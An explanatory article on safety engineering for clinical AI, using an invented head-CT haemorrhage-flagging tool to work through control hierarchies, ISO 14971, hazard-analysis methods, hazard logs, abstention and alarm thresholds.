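# Engineering measures for the safe use of AI in clinical care: system redesign, use protocols, interfaces, user training and user assessment

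## What the five measures are and where they come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) in clinical care is software that interprets medical data, such as scans or health records, to identify a condition or recommend a next step. Both the software and the people who use it make mistakes. Other fields have dealt with fallible machines for much longer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points to the long history of safety engineering in aircraft flight control, engine control and nuclear reactor control, where the aim is a system that does its job with minimal harm even when some components fail. Safety engineers also study how components, people and procedures interact, because these interactions can cause accidents even when no component has failed.

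Five measures apply this approach to clinical AI. A hospital or manufacturer can redesign the system around the tool, set rules for its use, make its output clear, train its users, and test whether those users can work with it safely. No single standard lists these five together, but they group established practices from device regulation, workplace safety and usability engineering. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists technical improvements, careful interface design, mandatory user training and changes to a device's intended use as ways to mitigate its risks. These correspond roughly to the first four measures. The fifth, testing with users, comes from human factors engineering, which applies knowledge of human abilities and limits to the design of equipment.

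### Clinical AI and the harm it can do

Image reading is among the most advanced and widely deployed uses of AI in healthcare, according to *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), which draws on interviews with 35 people who build, use or regulate such tools in England. The example used throughout is an invented hospital that reads 10,000 head CT scans a year. An AI tool flags the scans on which it detects signs of a brain haemorrhage, so that a radiologist can look at those first.

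Risk scores are calculated from the health record. Sepsis Watch, for example, uses a deep neural network to estimate a hospital patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Large language models (LLMs) are trained on text and produce free-text answers. Their two main clinical uses are advising clinicians on a diagnosis or treatment and drafting notes and summaries. An error in free text is easy to overlook because it may be one wrong dose in an otherwise fluent paragraph.

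Harm can follow from an *uncorrected error*: the tool is wrong and nobody puts it right. Petersen and colleagues collect some instructive ways of being wrong. One system diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital process data, almost regardless of the X-ray. Surgical ink on the skin swayed another, built to recognise melanoma. In the haemorrhage example, an uncorrected error takes two failures in a row, because the tool has to leave a bleed unflagged and the radiologist has to pass over it as well. The yearly number of bleeds lost in this way is a product:

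(scans that show a bleed) × (share of those the tool misses) × (share of the misses that no person catches)

A better model lowers the second factor. The last factor depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the tool's errors that the user notices and corrects. Much of the work on interfaces and training aims to raise this rate. But the two factors are not independent. A radiologist who has seen the tool succeed a thousand times may look less carefully at the scans it leaves unflagged, so the catch rate may be lower with a more accurate tool.

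Harm can also follow from a *mishandled output*, where the tool is right but a person misreads the result, ignores it or applies it to the wrong patient. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), a study with professionals in cardiac care, cites earlier work on AI summaries of glucose readings in which participants chose not to look at the algorithm's output, partly because they doubted its accuracy. Even if the output was accurate, it could not help anyone because it went unread. Petersen and colleagues report fieldwork by Elish and Watkins, who found that Sepsis Watch did not fit the hospital's procedures and hierarchies. Nurses had to do a lot of what Elish and Watkins call repair work before the system functioned there, and the scores were harder to communicate because the system challenged physicians' autonomy.

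### The basic terms

Device regulation distinguishes between terms that people often use interchangeably. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the tool failing to flag a bleed. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A *risk control* is any measure that lowers that probability or severity, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains with the controls in place. The *intended use* is the stated task, patients, users and setting for which the maker designed and tested the tool. Even a tool that is accurate within its intended use can be dangerous just outside it.

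A *use error* is an action or omission by the user that leads to a result the maker did not intend and the user did not expect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, and its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) adds that device failure must not be the sole cause of the result. This condition matters for AI because a use error can occur alongside a device failure. For example, if the maker expects a radiologist to read every scan, flagged or not, and the radiologist skims one on which the tool has missed a bleed, the omission is a use error even though the device also failed. The guidance depicts an overlap between hazards of device failure and hazards of use, and device errors that users do not correct fall largely within it. Deliberately reckless use or sabotage counts as "abnormal use", which no interface design can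 reasonably prevent.

The FDA also says that the probability of a use error is very hard to determine, and that many use errors are found only when someone watches people use the device. It therefore advises using the severity of the possible harm to decide whether a use error needs attention. With the haemorrhage tool, a use error that could lead to a missed bleed needs attention because a missed bleed can kill.

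*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to overlook what it omits, despite evidence against it. Unlike carelessness, it is partly caused by the tool's output. A radiologist who misses a bleed while using the tool might have seen it on the same scan without the tool.

### What recalls indicate about use

Devices already on the market offer some evidence on whether usage problems matter in practice. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA authorised between November 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), at a median of 458 days after authorisation. For each device, the researchers recorded the types of problem they found in an FDA database of adverse-event reports and in manufacturers' safety notices on regulators' websites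 in 18 European countries. They found usage problems, meaning use that departs from what the manufacturer expected, for 31 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of these 31 devices (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%).

That raw contrast could reflect other differences between the devices, so Ren and colleagues modelled the time to recall, adjusting for more than 30 characteristics and problem types. The hazard ratio for usage problems was 3.33, meaning that a device with a recorded usage problem had about 3.3 times the recall rate of an otherwise similar device without one. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true ratio with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.97 to 10.71. It includes 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers reported increased risk whenever the probability of a ratio above 1 reached 80%, which is a lenient threshold.

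Their abstract goes further and states that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls". The data don't show that these deviations triggered recalls, because the problem codes come from reports and notices about a device, not from the stated reason for its recall, and nothing in the published method requires a report to precede the recall. Usage problems came up for 12 recalled devices, only slightly more than the 11 with problems in running the software and the 10 with problems in the output. Of the 43 recalled devices, 29 combine software with hardware, so a usage problem may concern the handling of a machine and have little to do with an algorithm's advice. The number of recalls also doesn't measure how many patients were injured. The study gives a reason to take use as seriously as accuracy, but it does not show that better training or clearer screens would have prevented any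 of the recalls.

### The order of preference among controls

Safety engineers do not treat all risk controls as equals. The best-known ranking is the hierarchy of controls of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). As the CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* presents it, the ranking has five levels, from most to least effective in general:

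1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it no longer needs a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution puts something safer in its place, after a comparison of the new risks with the old.
3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from people.
4. Administrative controls change how people work. Training belongs here, as do job rotation, rest breaks and limits on access to dangerous machinery.
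5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, is the last resort.

The levels differ mainly in how much effort they require from people. According to the CDC, a good engineering control is part of the original design, needs little action from the user, resists tampering and does not make the work harder. Administrative controls and protective equipment work only as long as workers and supervisors keep up the effort they require.

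Evidence for this order comes from outside medicine. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 interventions. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly where the protection did not depend on someone choosing to use it. Safety training had little effect on its own, although the reviewers warn against concluding that it is dispensable. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and all of them concerned accidents to workers. Diagnostic errors, such as a radiologist missing a bleed, are quite different from these accidents, so the review supports the ranking for clinical AI only by analogy.

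Medical devices have an order of their own, in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing their risks. According to *Open ventilator evaluation framework*, a comparison of regulatory requirements in four countries, the standard's approach has become central to device approval in most jurisdictions since 2007. The FDA's guidance gives the order of preference with examples:

1. *Inherent safety by design.* The maker removes features that users select by mistake, fits connectors that cannot join the wrong parts, or makes displays easier to read.
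2. *Protective measures.* These include guards, alerts, warning screens and interlocks, which block an action until a condition holds.
3. *Information for safety.* The maker writes warnings into the manual and trains users to avoid the error.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) sets the same order. Manufacturers must reduce risks first through safe design and manufacture, then through protection measures where risks remain, and then through safety information and, where appropriate, training. They must bring the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the device as a whole, to a level they can judge acceptable, and must tell users what risk remains. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* cites the same three steps from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety in standards that applies beyond medicine.

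Written warnings and training rank last, the FDA explains, because they rely on the user to remember the information or look it up, the label may not be at hand when the user needs it, and knowledge from training decays. With an AI tool, the user may also have to catch problems that arose during its development. *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for AI in safety-critical work, traces how problems in the training data and testing of a clinical prediction tool pass down to the clinician, who must then notice them. Since other people introduced many of those problems, the analysis suggests that the tool may have increased the clinician's burden of risk.

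According to *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices*, ISO 14971 addresses manufacturers, does not apply to clinical decision-making and sets no acceptable level of risk. A hospital that buys the haemorrhage tool can use the standard's reasoning, but it has to decide for itself how many missed bleeds it will accept.

### Where the five measures fall

Neither ranking mentions the five measures as such, so their placement below is inferred from the examples that the CDC and the FDA give.

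| Measure | Level in the hierarchy of controls | Step in the ISO 14971 order | In the haemorrhage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System redesign | Elimination, substitution or engineering | Safe design or protective measures | The tool can move a scan up the reading queue but cannot take one out of it |
| Use protocol | Administrative, or engineering if software enforces it | Information for safety, or protective measure if software enforces it | Radiologists record their own reading before they see the flag |
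| Interface | Mostly engineering | All three steps, depending on the feature | The flag shows the patient's name and outlines the suspected bleed |
| User training | Administrative | Information for safety | Radiologists practise on scans the tool got wrong |
| User assessment | None | None | Radiologists read test scans that include known misses |

Interface features fall at different levels of the ISO order, so the interface should not be ranked high or low as a whole. In the FDA's examples, a legible display counts as safe design, a warning screen as a protective measure and a caution in the manual as information. A warning about possible errors under every output appears on the screen but works like a caution in the manual, because the user has to read it and act on it every time.

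A protocol can move up the ranking if software enforces it. A written rule that radiologists must record their own reading before they see the AI's flag depends on their memory and on how busy they are. If the software withholds the flag until they have recorded a reading, the rule becomes an interlock.

Safe design, the top-ranked measure, is especially easy to misapply to AI. One of the FDA's examples of it is automating functions that people tend to get wrong by hand, and a maker could describe nearly any clinical AI tool that way. But such automation removes one hazard and introduces others, including automation bias. ISO 14971 accounts for this by requiring the maker to provide objective evidence that each control works and to check that it neither adds new risks nor increases known ones, as *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* notes in an account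 of software in a radiotherapy unit.

User assessment is not a level in the hierarchy of controls because a test alone makes nothing safer. The CDC keeps "train and evaluate" separate from its five levels, as a way to check that the chosen controls work. The FDA likewise places validation testing after the choice of controls. At least 15 people from each group of intended users perform the critical tasks under realistic conditions, and the results should show no serious use error that a design change could remove. This procedure tests the device, but the same reasoning applies if a hospital tests its users. If several radiologists overlook an abnormality that the AI is known to have missed in a test scan, patients are no safer until the hospital changes the display, repeats the training or withholds access to the tool. Withholding access is an administrative control, and the test results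 can justify it.

Lower-ranked measures are still needed when a higher-ranked one is in place. OSHA's *The Hierarchy of Controls* (2025), a worksheet from the US workplace-safety regulator, gives the example of an exhaust system that draws fumes away from workers. The system is an engineering control, but it still requires training and periodic inspection.

### Whether the ranking suits healthcare

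Some patient safety researchers doubt that hospitals should adopt the hierarchy at all. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, studied clinical teams at four hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. The teams had looked for hazards on their own wards and then planned 42 risk controls. Under the hierarchy, 35 of these were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution, a new standard pump for preventing blood clots. Liberati and colleagues suspect that this result at least partly reflects flaws in the hierarchy, rather than poor choices by the hospitals. They point out that "training" can mean a lecture or an immersive team simulation, yet both are labelled "weak". The hierarchy also leaves out whether a control fits its hazard and whether managers and senior clinicians support it.

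The objection has force, but the study cannot settle the dispute because Liberati and colleagues classified plans and did not measure whether any of the 42 controls reduced harm. The count shows which controls clinical teams choose, which is compatible with either reading. Matching the control to the hazard also does not always favour training, although Liberati and colleagues cite the suggestion that teaching may do more than engineering where a hazard stems from ignorance of a procedure. For example, a radiologist might rely on the haemorrhage tool for a child without knowing that its maker had tested it only on adults. Telling the radiologist would help, but a software block on children's scans would help more and would still work after the radiologist had forgotten.

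The ranking is most useful as a search order, in which a hospital looks first for a change that requires nothing of the user and accepts one that depends on the user only when there is no alternative. But the ranking can't be used to identify which failure the hospital is facing. A radiologist who knows the tool's limits well and still misses a bleed at four in the morning does not need more training. Tracing the problem to the reading queue, the display or the staffing of the night shift requires an analysis of how the miss happened, or could happen.

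## Finding what can go wrong before choosing a measure

The hospital works in a fixed order. It first writes down what the tool is for, because staff can't recognise misuse until the intended use is defined. It then maps the work around the tool, lists the hazards, traces their causes, and estimates how severe and how probable each harm is. Finally, it records every hazard with its control and the person responsible for it. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* (Luxardo, Tase and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence for manufacturers under ISO 14971.

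### Intended use and workflow

The statement of intended use names the medical condition, patients, users and setting, and explains how the device works. Manufacturers must also document any misuse they can reasonably foresee. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a tool that helps general practitioners decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. The tool is for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of the disease. It is not intended for emergency care or to replace the doctor's decision on follow-up, such as a CT scan.

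For the haemorrhage tool, the statement might limit use to adult head CTs read by radiologists, with the flag used only to set the reading order. It would exclude children's scans and forbid treating an unflagged scan as clear. Each exclusion needs a practical check, such as a software block on children's scans.

Users are hard to describe well because the same fault endangers some people more than others. Luxardo and colleagues give the example of a failing insulin pump, which affects a newly diagnosed patient with poorly controlled diabetes differently from an experienced one. In radiology, the word "radiologist" covers both a specialist at noon and a trainee alone at night, who are not equally likely to notice a bleed that the tool has missed.

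The staff then draw the workflow, following a scan from the scanner through the tool and the reading queue to the report and the treating doctor. Experience from radiotherapy, where such analyses have appeared since 2007, suggests that the workflow deserves more attention than the machine. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites a task group of American medical physicists, which found that errors came more often from workflow and process than from equipment and software. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, a review, found that the most consistent weak points were where people work with computers under time pressure. A map of only the daytime routine would therefore miss the conditions that matter most.

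Once the map is complete, the team lists hazards. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in describing hazards as states the whole system should never be in. For example, the team would list "a scan with a bleed is reported as clear" rather than "the model misses faint bleeds", which describes only one component. Wording the hazard this way prompts the team to examine the queue, the display and the staffing as well as the model.

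### Three ways to search

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the team asks how each step on the process map could fail, what would follow and why it might happen. The team then scores each failure for occurrence, severity and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, with a high detectability score for failures that are hard to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number*. In the haemorrhage example, one step is sending the flag to the reading queue. If the network drops the message, this step fails and a patient with a bleed waits in turn.

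FMEA suits sequences in which parts break or people skip steps. But it is slow and depends heavily on the experts' experience, as Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. Its main weakness for clinical AI is that it starts from failures, so it can miss problems that involve no obvious failure at any step, such as a radiologist coming to trust a good tool a little too much.

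In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method that originated in the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early", "late" and "other than" to each step or flow of information. For the flag, "late" means it arrives after the radiologist has signed the report, "other than" means it is attached to the wrong patient, and "more" means there are so many flags that radiologists stop looking at them. The guide words prompt the team to consider deviations that nobody has seen yet, so HAZOP is useful for a new tool with no incident history and for the points where two computer systems exchange data.

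*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), as Leveson presents it in *STPA Handbook*, looks for unsafe actions in a system of people and machines, even when no component has failed. In STPA, a controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process based on its model of that process's state. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, illustrates this with a spacecraft. The vibration of its unfolding legs produced a touchdown signal, so the computer registered the craft as landed and shut off the thrusters in mid-air. A radiologist who assumes a scan is clear because the AI did not flag it makes a similar mistake.

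In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) compare the methods and rate only STPA as explicitly modelling the interaction between people and AI. They rate HAZOP "moderate" because it does not model feedback or trust. They chose STPA for their own study, so their comparison is not neutral, but it fits how the methods work.

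*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 analyses. In one, a team applied both FMEA and STPA to the same radiosurgery process. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. These counts do not show which method is better, because a scenario and a failure mode are different units. Hindmarsh and colleagues conclude that the two methods focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes and remedies. A hospital with limited time could use FMEA for the path the data takes, HAZOP for the handover between systems, and STPA for what happens in the reading room.

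### One unsafe action worked through

Hagiwara and colleagues applied STPA to software that helps clinicians diagnose disease from images. One action they analyzed was the clinician's check of the software's diagnosis.

1. *Purpose.* They name four losses to prevent, among them harm to the patient and delayed or incorrect treatment. Five hazards can lead to these losses. One is that the clinician relies too heavily on the system, and the matching constraint is that the clinician must not do so.
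2. *Control structure.* The clinician runs the software, can ask it for clarification, verifies its output and makes the final diagnosis. The software supplies a diagnosis, and a separate module supplies explanations.
3. *Unsafe control actions.* For every action, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if someone omits it, performs it wrongly, performs it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long. This gives 12 unsafe control actions. If the clinician does not adequately review the output, that is number 10 on their list.
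4. *Loss scenarios.* They then look for reasons why each unsafe action might occur, and arrive at 22 scenarios. In one, the explanation is technically correct but does not match how the clinician thinks about the case, so the clinician misreads it.

For the wording of step 3, JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a tip sheet from a Japanese association for embedded systems, breaks an unsafe control action into five parts: who acts, whether they provide the action, the action itself, the context, and the hazard it leads to. In the haemorrhage example, the entry could read: "The radiologist | does not provide | a full search of the scan | when the tool has left a bleed unflagged | so the scan goes out as clear." The context is the most useful part, because skimming an unflagged scan does no harm if the scan is clear. The radiologist cannot tell in advance which scans are clear.

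Hagiwara and colleagues propose addressing the unverified diagnosis with reminders to verify, prompts to reflect and an uncluttered screen. These remedies are narrower than the problem because the analysts excluded faulty data and algorithmic failures from the start, then gave priority to screen design and trust. Their analysis was therefore unlikely to produce remedies for long queues or thinly staffed night shifts. Their constraint that clinicians "must not rely too heavily" on the system only restates the hazard as a prohibition. An engineer could do more with a testable constraint, such as "the software does not show the flag until the radiologist has recorded a reading".

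No clinician has tested their prototype yet. They measured how well different explanation methods agreed on 40 images of skin lesions, because low agreement is meant to trigger a warning. On a scale from 0 to 1, they count agreement of 0.4 or less as low, but two methods that highlight regions of the image agreed at only 0.13 on average, with little spread. At that threshold, the warning would appear on most images and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it, so even a control that comes from a careful hazard analysis needs its own hazard analysis.

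### The haemorrhage tool in numbers

The invented hospital can illustrate how much of the risk depends on the users. The figures below are also invented, and were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Of the 10,000 scans a year, 500 show a bleed. Radiologists working without the tool miss 20 of these bleeds. The tool has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 450 of the bleeds and leaves 50 unflagged. Its specificity is also 90%, so it wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 scans without a bleed. Of its 1,400 flags, 450 (32%) are correct.

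Some bleeds are hard for both radiologists and the tool to detect. Of the 20 bleeds that radiologists miss unaided, 8 are among the 50 that the tool misses, so radiologists working alone find 42 of those 50, or 84%. With the tool, they would still find 84% of those 50 if they read unflagged scans as carefully as before.

Now suppose that radiologists using the tool miss 1% of the bleeds it flags, which is 4.5 a year on average. The yearly total is then:

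missed bleeds = 4.5 + 50 × (1 − catch rate)

| Catch rate | Flagged bleeds missed | Unflagged bleeds missed | Total missed | Compared with no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 | 7.5 fewer |
| 69% | 4.5 | 15.5 | 20 | No change |
| 50% | 4.5 | 25 | 29.5 | 9.5 more |

The tool breaks even when the total number of missed bleeds equals the 20 missed without it. That allows 15.5 misses among the 50 unflagged bleeds, or 31%, so radiologists have to catch the other 69%.

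The tool is the same in every row. If radiologists stay as careful as before, it prevents more than a third of the missed bleeds. If their catch rate falls by 15 percentage points, the benefit is gone, and if it falls further, patients are worse off than without the tool. An accurate tool can therefore increase harm just because its users become less careful, even though every test of the software still shows 90%.

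The break-even catch rate also depends on how radiologists treat the flags. Two in three flags are false, so radiologists may begin to dismiss them. If they missed 2% of flagged bleeds instead of 1%, the break-even catch rate would rise to 78%. The calculation counts only missed bleeds, so it leaves out the benefit of reading flagged bleeds sooner and the harm of delaying other urgent scans behind 950 falsely flagged ones.

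### When nobody knows the probabilities

Before the tool is in use, the hospital does not know its radiologists' catch rate, so it may not yet be able to estimate how likely a missed bleed is. It can still work out what the catch rate would have to be, and test whether the rate could fall below 70 or 80%. The other inputs are easier to obtain, because the hospital can measure the tool's sensitivity on its own past scans.

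For some hazards, the team cannot estimate even a plausible range for the probability of harm. According to Luxardo and colleagues, ISO 14971 then requires the manufacturer to document the expected consequences and use them when evaluating and controlling the risk. The FDA similarly advises judging use errors by their severity. Relying on severity is cautious, but it ranks hazards poorly, since almost any error in diagnosing a brain haemorrhage could contribute to a death. Among hazards of equal severity, the team might start with those that staff are least likely to notice in time.

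Many teams instead guess the probability and put a number on it. The result is usually a risk priority number, which looks more exact than it is. The formula multiplies the scores for severity, occurrence and detectability, but these scores are only ranks, so a severity of 10 is not twice as bad as a severity of 5. A failure with an occurrence of 2, a severity of 10 and a detectability of 5 scores 100, and so does one with an occurrence of 10, a severity of 2 and the same detectability, although the first may kill a patient and the second may only delay a report.

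The cut-off for "high risk" also varies. Hindmarsh and colleagues list thresholds from 20 to 300, even among teams using ten-point scales. One radiosurgery team tried several rules for identifying serious risks on the same 99 failure modes. Five had an average score above 150, 16 had a score above 200 from at least one rater, and 30 had the maximum severity from at least one rater. The number of serious risks thus depended on how the team combined its raters' scores. Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against comparing scores between hospitals. Dobbe, again following Leveson, suggests that probabilistic analysis may not be the best way to understand risk, because a low probability does not describe the scenario that someone has to prevent.

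The scores are defensible when used only to compare failures within one analysis, as many of the radiotherapy teams did, because a rough ranking is enough for that. Scoring can also expose disagreement, such as when a nurse rates a failure 8 and an engineer rates it 3 because one may know something the other doesn't. A team can avoid the worst effects of multiplying the scores by recording severity separately and reviewing every potentially fatal hazard, whatever its total. Sixteen of the reviewed analyses set such a severity threshold alongside their other criteria.

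### Why large language models strain the method

Unlike a flagging tool, which has one task, a general-purpose LLM responds to whatever the user types, so the first step of the analysis, writing down the intended use, may never be complete. Onitiu and colleagues imagine their lung cancer tool built on an LLM. One doctor asks it to examine an X-ray and report on suspected lung cancer, and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess from the patient's notes. The second request extends the tool's use to lung disease in general, although nobody changed the software or decided to extend its use. The prompt also includes the doctor's suspicion, and if the notes leave out a relevant finding, the answer is likely to confirm that suspicion.

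Estimating the risk is just as difficult. LLMs sometimes *hallucinate*, or produce fabricated content. In the imagined case, the model adds symptoms of pneumonia that are not in the notes and wrongly diagnoses empyema, a collection of pus around the lung. Nobody can say how often this will happen across all possible prompts, so the maker can rate the risk only by its severity. The tool looks too unreliable to use if the maker assumes the worst case for every hallucination, but a dangerous hallucination can pass as acceptable if the maker treats them all as a normal property of the software and rates them low. Further training with human feedback can penalise obvious falsehoods, but the invented symptoms are medically plausible and wrong only for this patient.

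Onitiu and colleagues propose that makers "walk backward" from what the model can do within a type of language task, such as answering questions, to the uses that could arise from it. Makers would then decide which questions the tool is for, how users should phrase them and which remaining errors are tolerable for each task, and would keep monitoring after release. These steps would supplement the existing process. The argument is conceptual and based on an imagined product, so it remains unclear whether a manufacturer could carry out the steps, or when it would finish exploring a general model's abilities.

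A more direct option for a hospital is to restrict what the model will respond to, which Onitiu and colleagues mention among the methods open to makers. If doctors can choose only from a fixed set of questions about a defined group of patients, the team can apply guide words to each question and again list unsafe actions. The tool becomes less flexible, and the team still has to test whether the restriction holds.

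### The hazard log

The results go into a *hazard log*, a running record of every hazard and what the organisation has done about it. In England, developers and adopters of digital health technology must carry out a risk assessment, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. Developers follow the standard DCB0129, and adopters, including hospitals, follow DCB0160. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) extends DCB0160 to medical devices, which the standard had previously excluded. NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

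A log has to follow each hazard over time. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, calls for a record that runs from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. For the invented hospital, one entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool leaves a bleed unflagged and the radiologist reports the scan as clear |
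| Possible causes | Faint bleed; trust after months of correct results; long queue at night |
| Severity | Death or permanent disability |
| Probability | Unknown; net harm if the catch rate falls below roughly 70 to 80% |
| Control | The software withholds the flag until the radiologist has recorded a reading |
| New hazard from the control | The scan's place in the queue may give the flag away |
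| Owner | Head of radiology |
| Residual risk | Unknown until tests show the catch rate |
| Next review | After any software update or missed bleed |

The owner should be someone who can change the control. *What's my role?* draws on earlier work describing three ways responsibility goes wrong: nobody has the task, two people have it, or the person who has it doesn't know. The analysis also uses the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for a system's outputs without having created or fully understood them. Naming the night radiologist as owner of the missed-bleed hazard would make that person a liability sink, because they control neither the software nor the staffing.

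The control column also needs scrutiny, because a thorough analysis can still end in weak remedies. Of the radiotherapy analyses that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, 62% recommended new or changed procedures, 54% recommended checks and 44% recommended training. Very few proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of the error. Hindmarsh and colleagues suggest that adding a check is quicker and easier than redesigning the process, and that a hospital often cannot change a vendor's hardware or software. In those cases, they argue, the vendor must be responsible for the fix.

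## Redesigning the system so that errors do less harm

Once the hospital has listed its hazards, it can look for changes that remove them before asking anyone to be more careful. Roughly in order of strength, the changes for an AI tool range from leaving out a dangerous function to planning for when the tool stops working. Each has a drawback, usually more false alarms, more staff time or fewer patients who benefit from the tool.

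### Leaving out functions and narrowing the task

The surest way to prevent a dangerous output is to build a tool that cannot produce it. The hypothetical haemorrhage tool can move a scan up the reading queue, but it has no "clear" label and cannot close a report, so a radiologist must read every scan before it is reported as clear. This takes time, because radiologists still have to read all 8,600 unflagged scans in full. Some false reassurance also remains, because radiologists know that a scan without a flag got a low score.

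When an LLM drafts discharge letters, ordinary software can copy the drug doses from the prescribing record, so that the model writes only the text around them and has no opportunity to invent a dose. An error already in the record would still pass into the letter.

Limiting a tool to a narrower task or patient group avoids the hazard of results for patients on whom nobody has tested it, but it also means the tool covers fewer diagnoses. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, estimate that complete diagnostic coverage would take between 50,000 and 150,000 single-task tools, and that the devices regulators have cleared so far cover less than 1% of that range. The estimate depends on how finely they divide diseases by subtype, severity, patient group and equipment, and a coarser division gives 4,500 to 18,750. On either estimate, a hospital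 that accepts only narrow tools will have none for most of what it diagnoses.

A general-purpose model covers far more tasks, but its errors are harder to limit. Toma and Yusupov cite a test in which Hong and colleagues gave five such models a head CT. One model mistook a stroke from a blocked vessel for a haemorrhage and placed it on the wrong side of the brain, which could lead to the wrong treatment. The test used a single case, and all five models now have successors, so it is weak evidence of how often current models make such errors.

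### Rejecting scans and withholding results

Scans outside a model's intended use should never reach it. Software can check the patient's age, the body part and the type of scan before the model runs, and send unsuitable scans straight to ordinary reading. Such a filter can prevent failures like the one Toma and Yusupov describe, in which the specificity of classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages fell sharply on children's wrist X-rays, where the growth plates make the bones look different.

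An age rule is easy to implement, but it works only if the recorded age is right, and it cannot exclude patients with unusual features that nobody thought to list, such as a metal clip from earlier surgery. For those cases, Toma and Yusupov propose a second algorithm that measures how much a patient differs from the training population and warns the clinician, but they report no test of it. Such an algorithm would need its own threshold, and it would accept some unsuitable scans and reject some suitable ones.

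When the filter rejects scans from patients unlike those in the training data, those scans wait in the ordinary queue. This is reasonable if the tool would have been unreliable for those patients. The hospital should still count the excluded patients by group, because if most of them belong to one group, that group will get slower care than everyone else.

*Abstention* happens after the model has run. If the score falls in a middle band, the tool withholds its result and marks the scan "no result" to show the radiologist that nothing has been ruled out. This avoids the false reassurance of an unflagged borderline scan.

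The earlier figures for the invented hospital can show the size of the effect. Suppose the tool abstains on the 1,000 scans with scores closest to the threshold, and that these contain 40 bleeds, 30 of which it would have left unflagged. Now 440 bleeds carry a flag, 20 have none and 40 arrive marked "no result". In the earlier calculation, radiologists who caught only half of the unflagged bleeds missed 29.5 bleeds a year. If they still catch half of the unflagged ones, but read the "no result" scans with their old care and catch 84% of the bleeds there, the total becomes:

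missed bleeds = 4.4 (flagged) + 10 (unflagged) + 6.4 (no result) = 20.8

That brings the number of missed bleeds nearly back to 20 a year, the number radiologists missed without the tool. But 1,000 scans get no help from the tool, and ten bleeds it would have flagged no longer move to the front of the queue.

Abstention only helps with errors that the model scores as borderline. If a faint bleed gets the same low score as a healthy brain, the tool will still leave it unflagged. Widening the abstention band enough to include the bleed would also take in a large share of the healthy scans.

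### Moving the alarm threshold

Lowering the score at which the tool raises a flag leaves fewer bleeds unflagged but produces more false flags. In the table, a hypothetical lower threshold raises the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 95% and reduces its specificity from 90% to 80%. Radiologists catch 84% of unflagged bleeds in both columns.

| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 450 | 475 |
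| Bleeds left unflagged | 50 | 25 |
| False flags | 950 | 1,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 32% | 20% |
| Total missed, if radiologists miss 1% of flagged bleeds | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| Total missed, if radiologists miss 2% of flagged bleeds | 17 | 13.5 |

The lower threshold gives fewer missed bleeds in both rows, but the extra false flags may move the radiologists from the first row to the second. If they go from missing 1% of flagged bleeds to missing 2% because four flags in five are now wrong, total missed bleeds rise from 12.5 to 13.5, and the hospital has 950 more false flags with no benefit. Nearly a quarter of all scans would also carry a flag, so moving flagged scans to the front of the queue would help much less.

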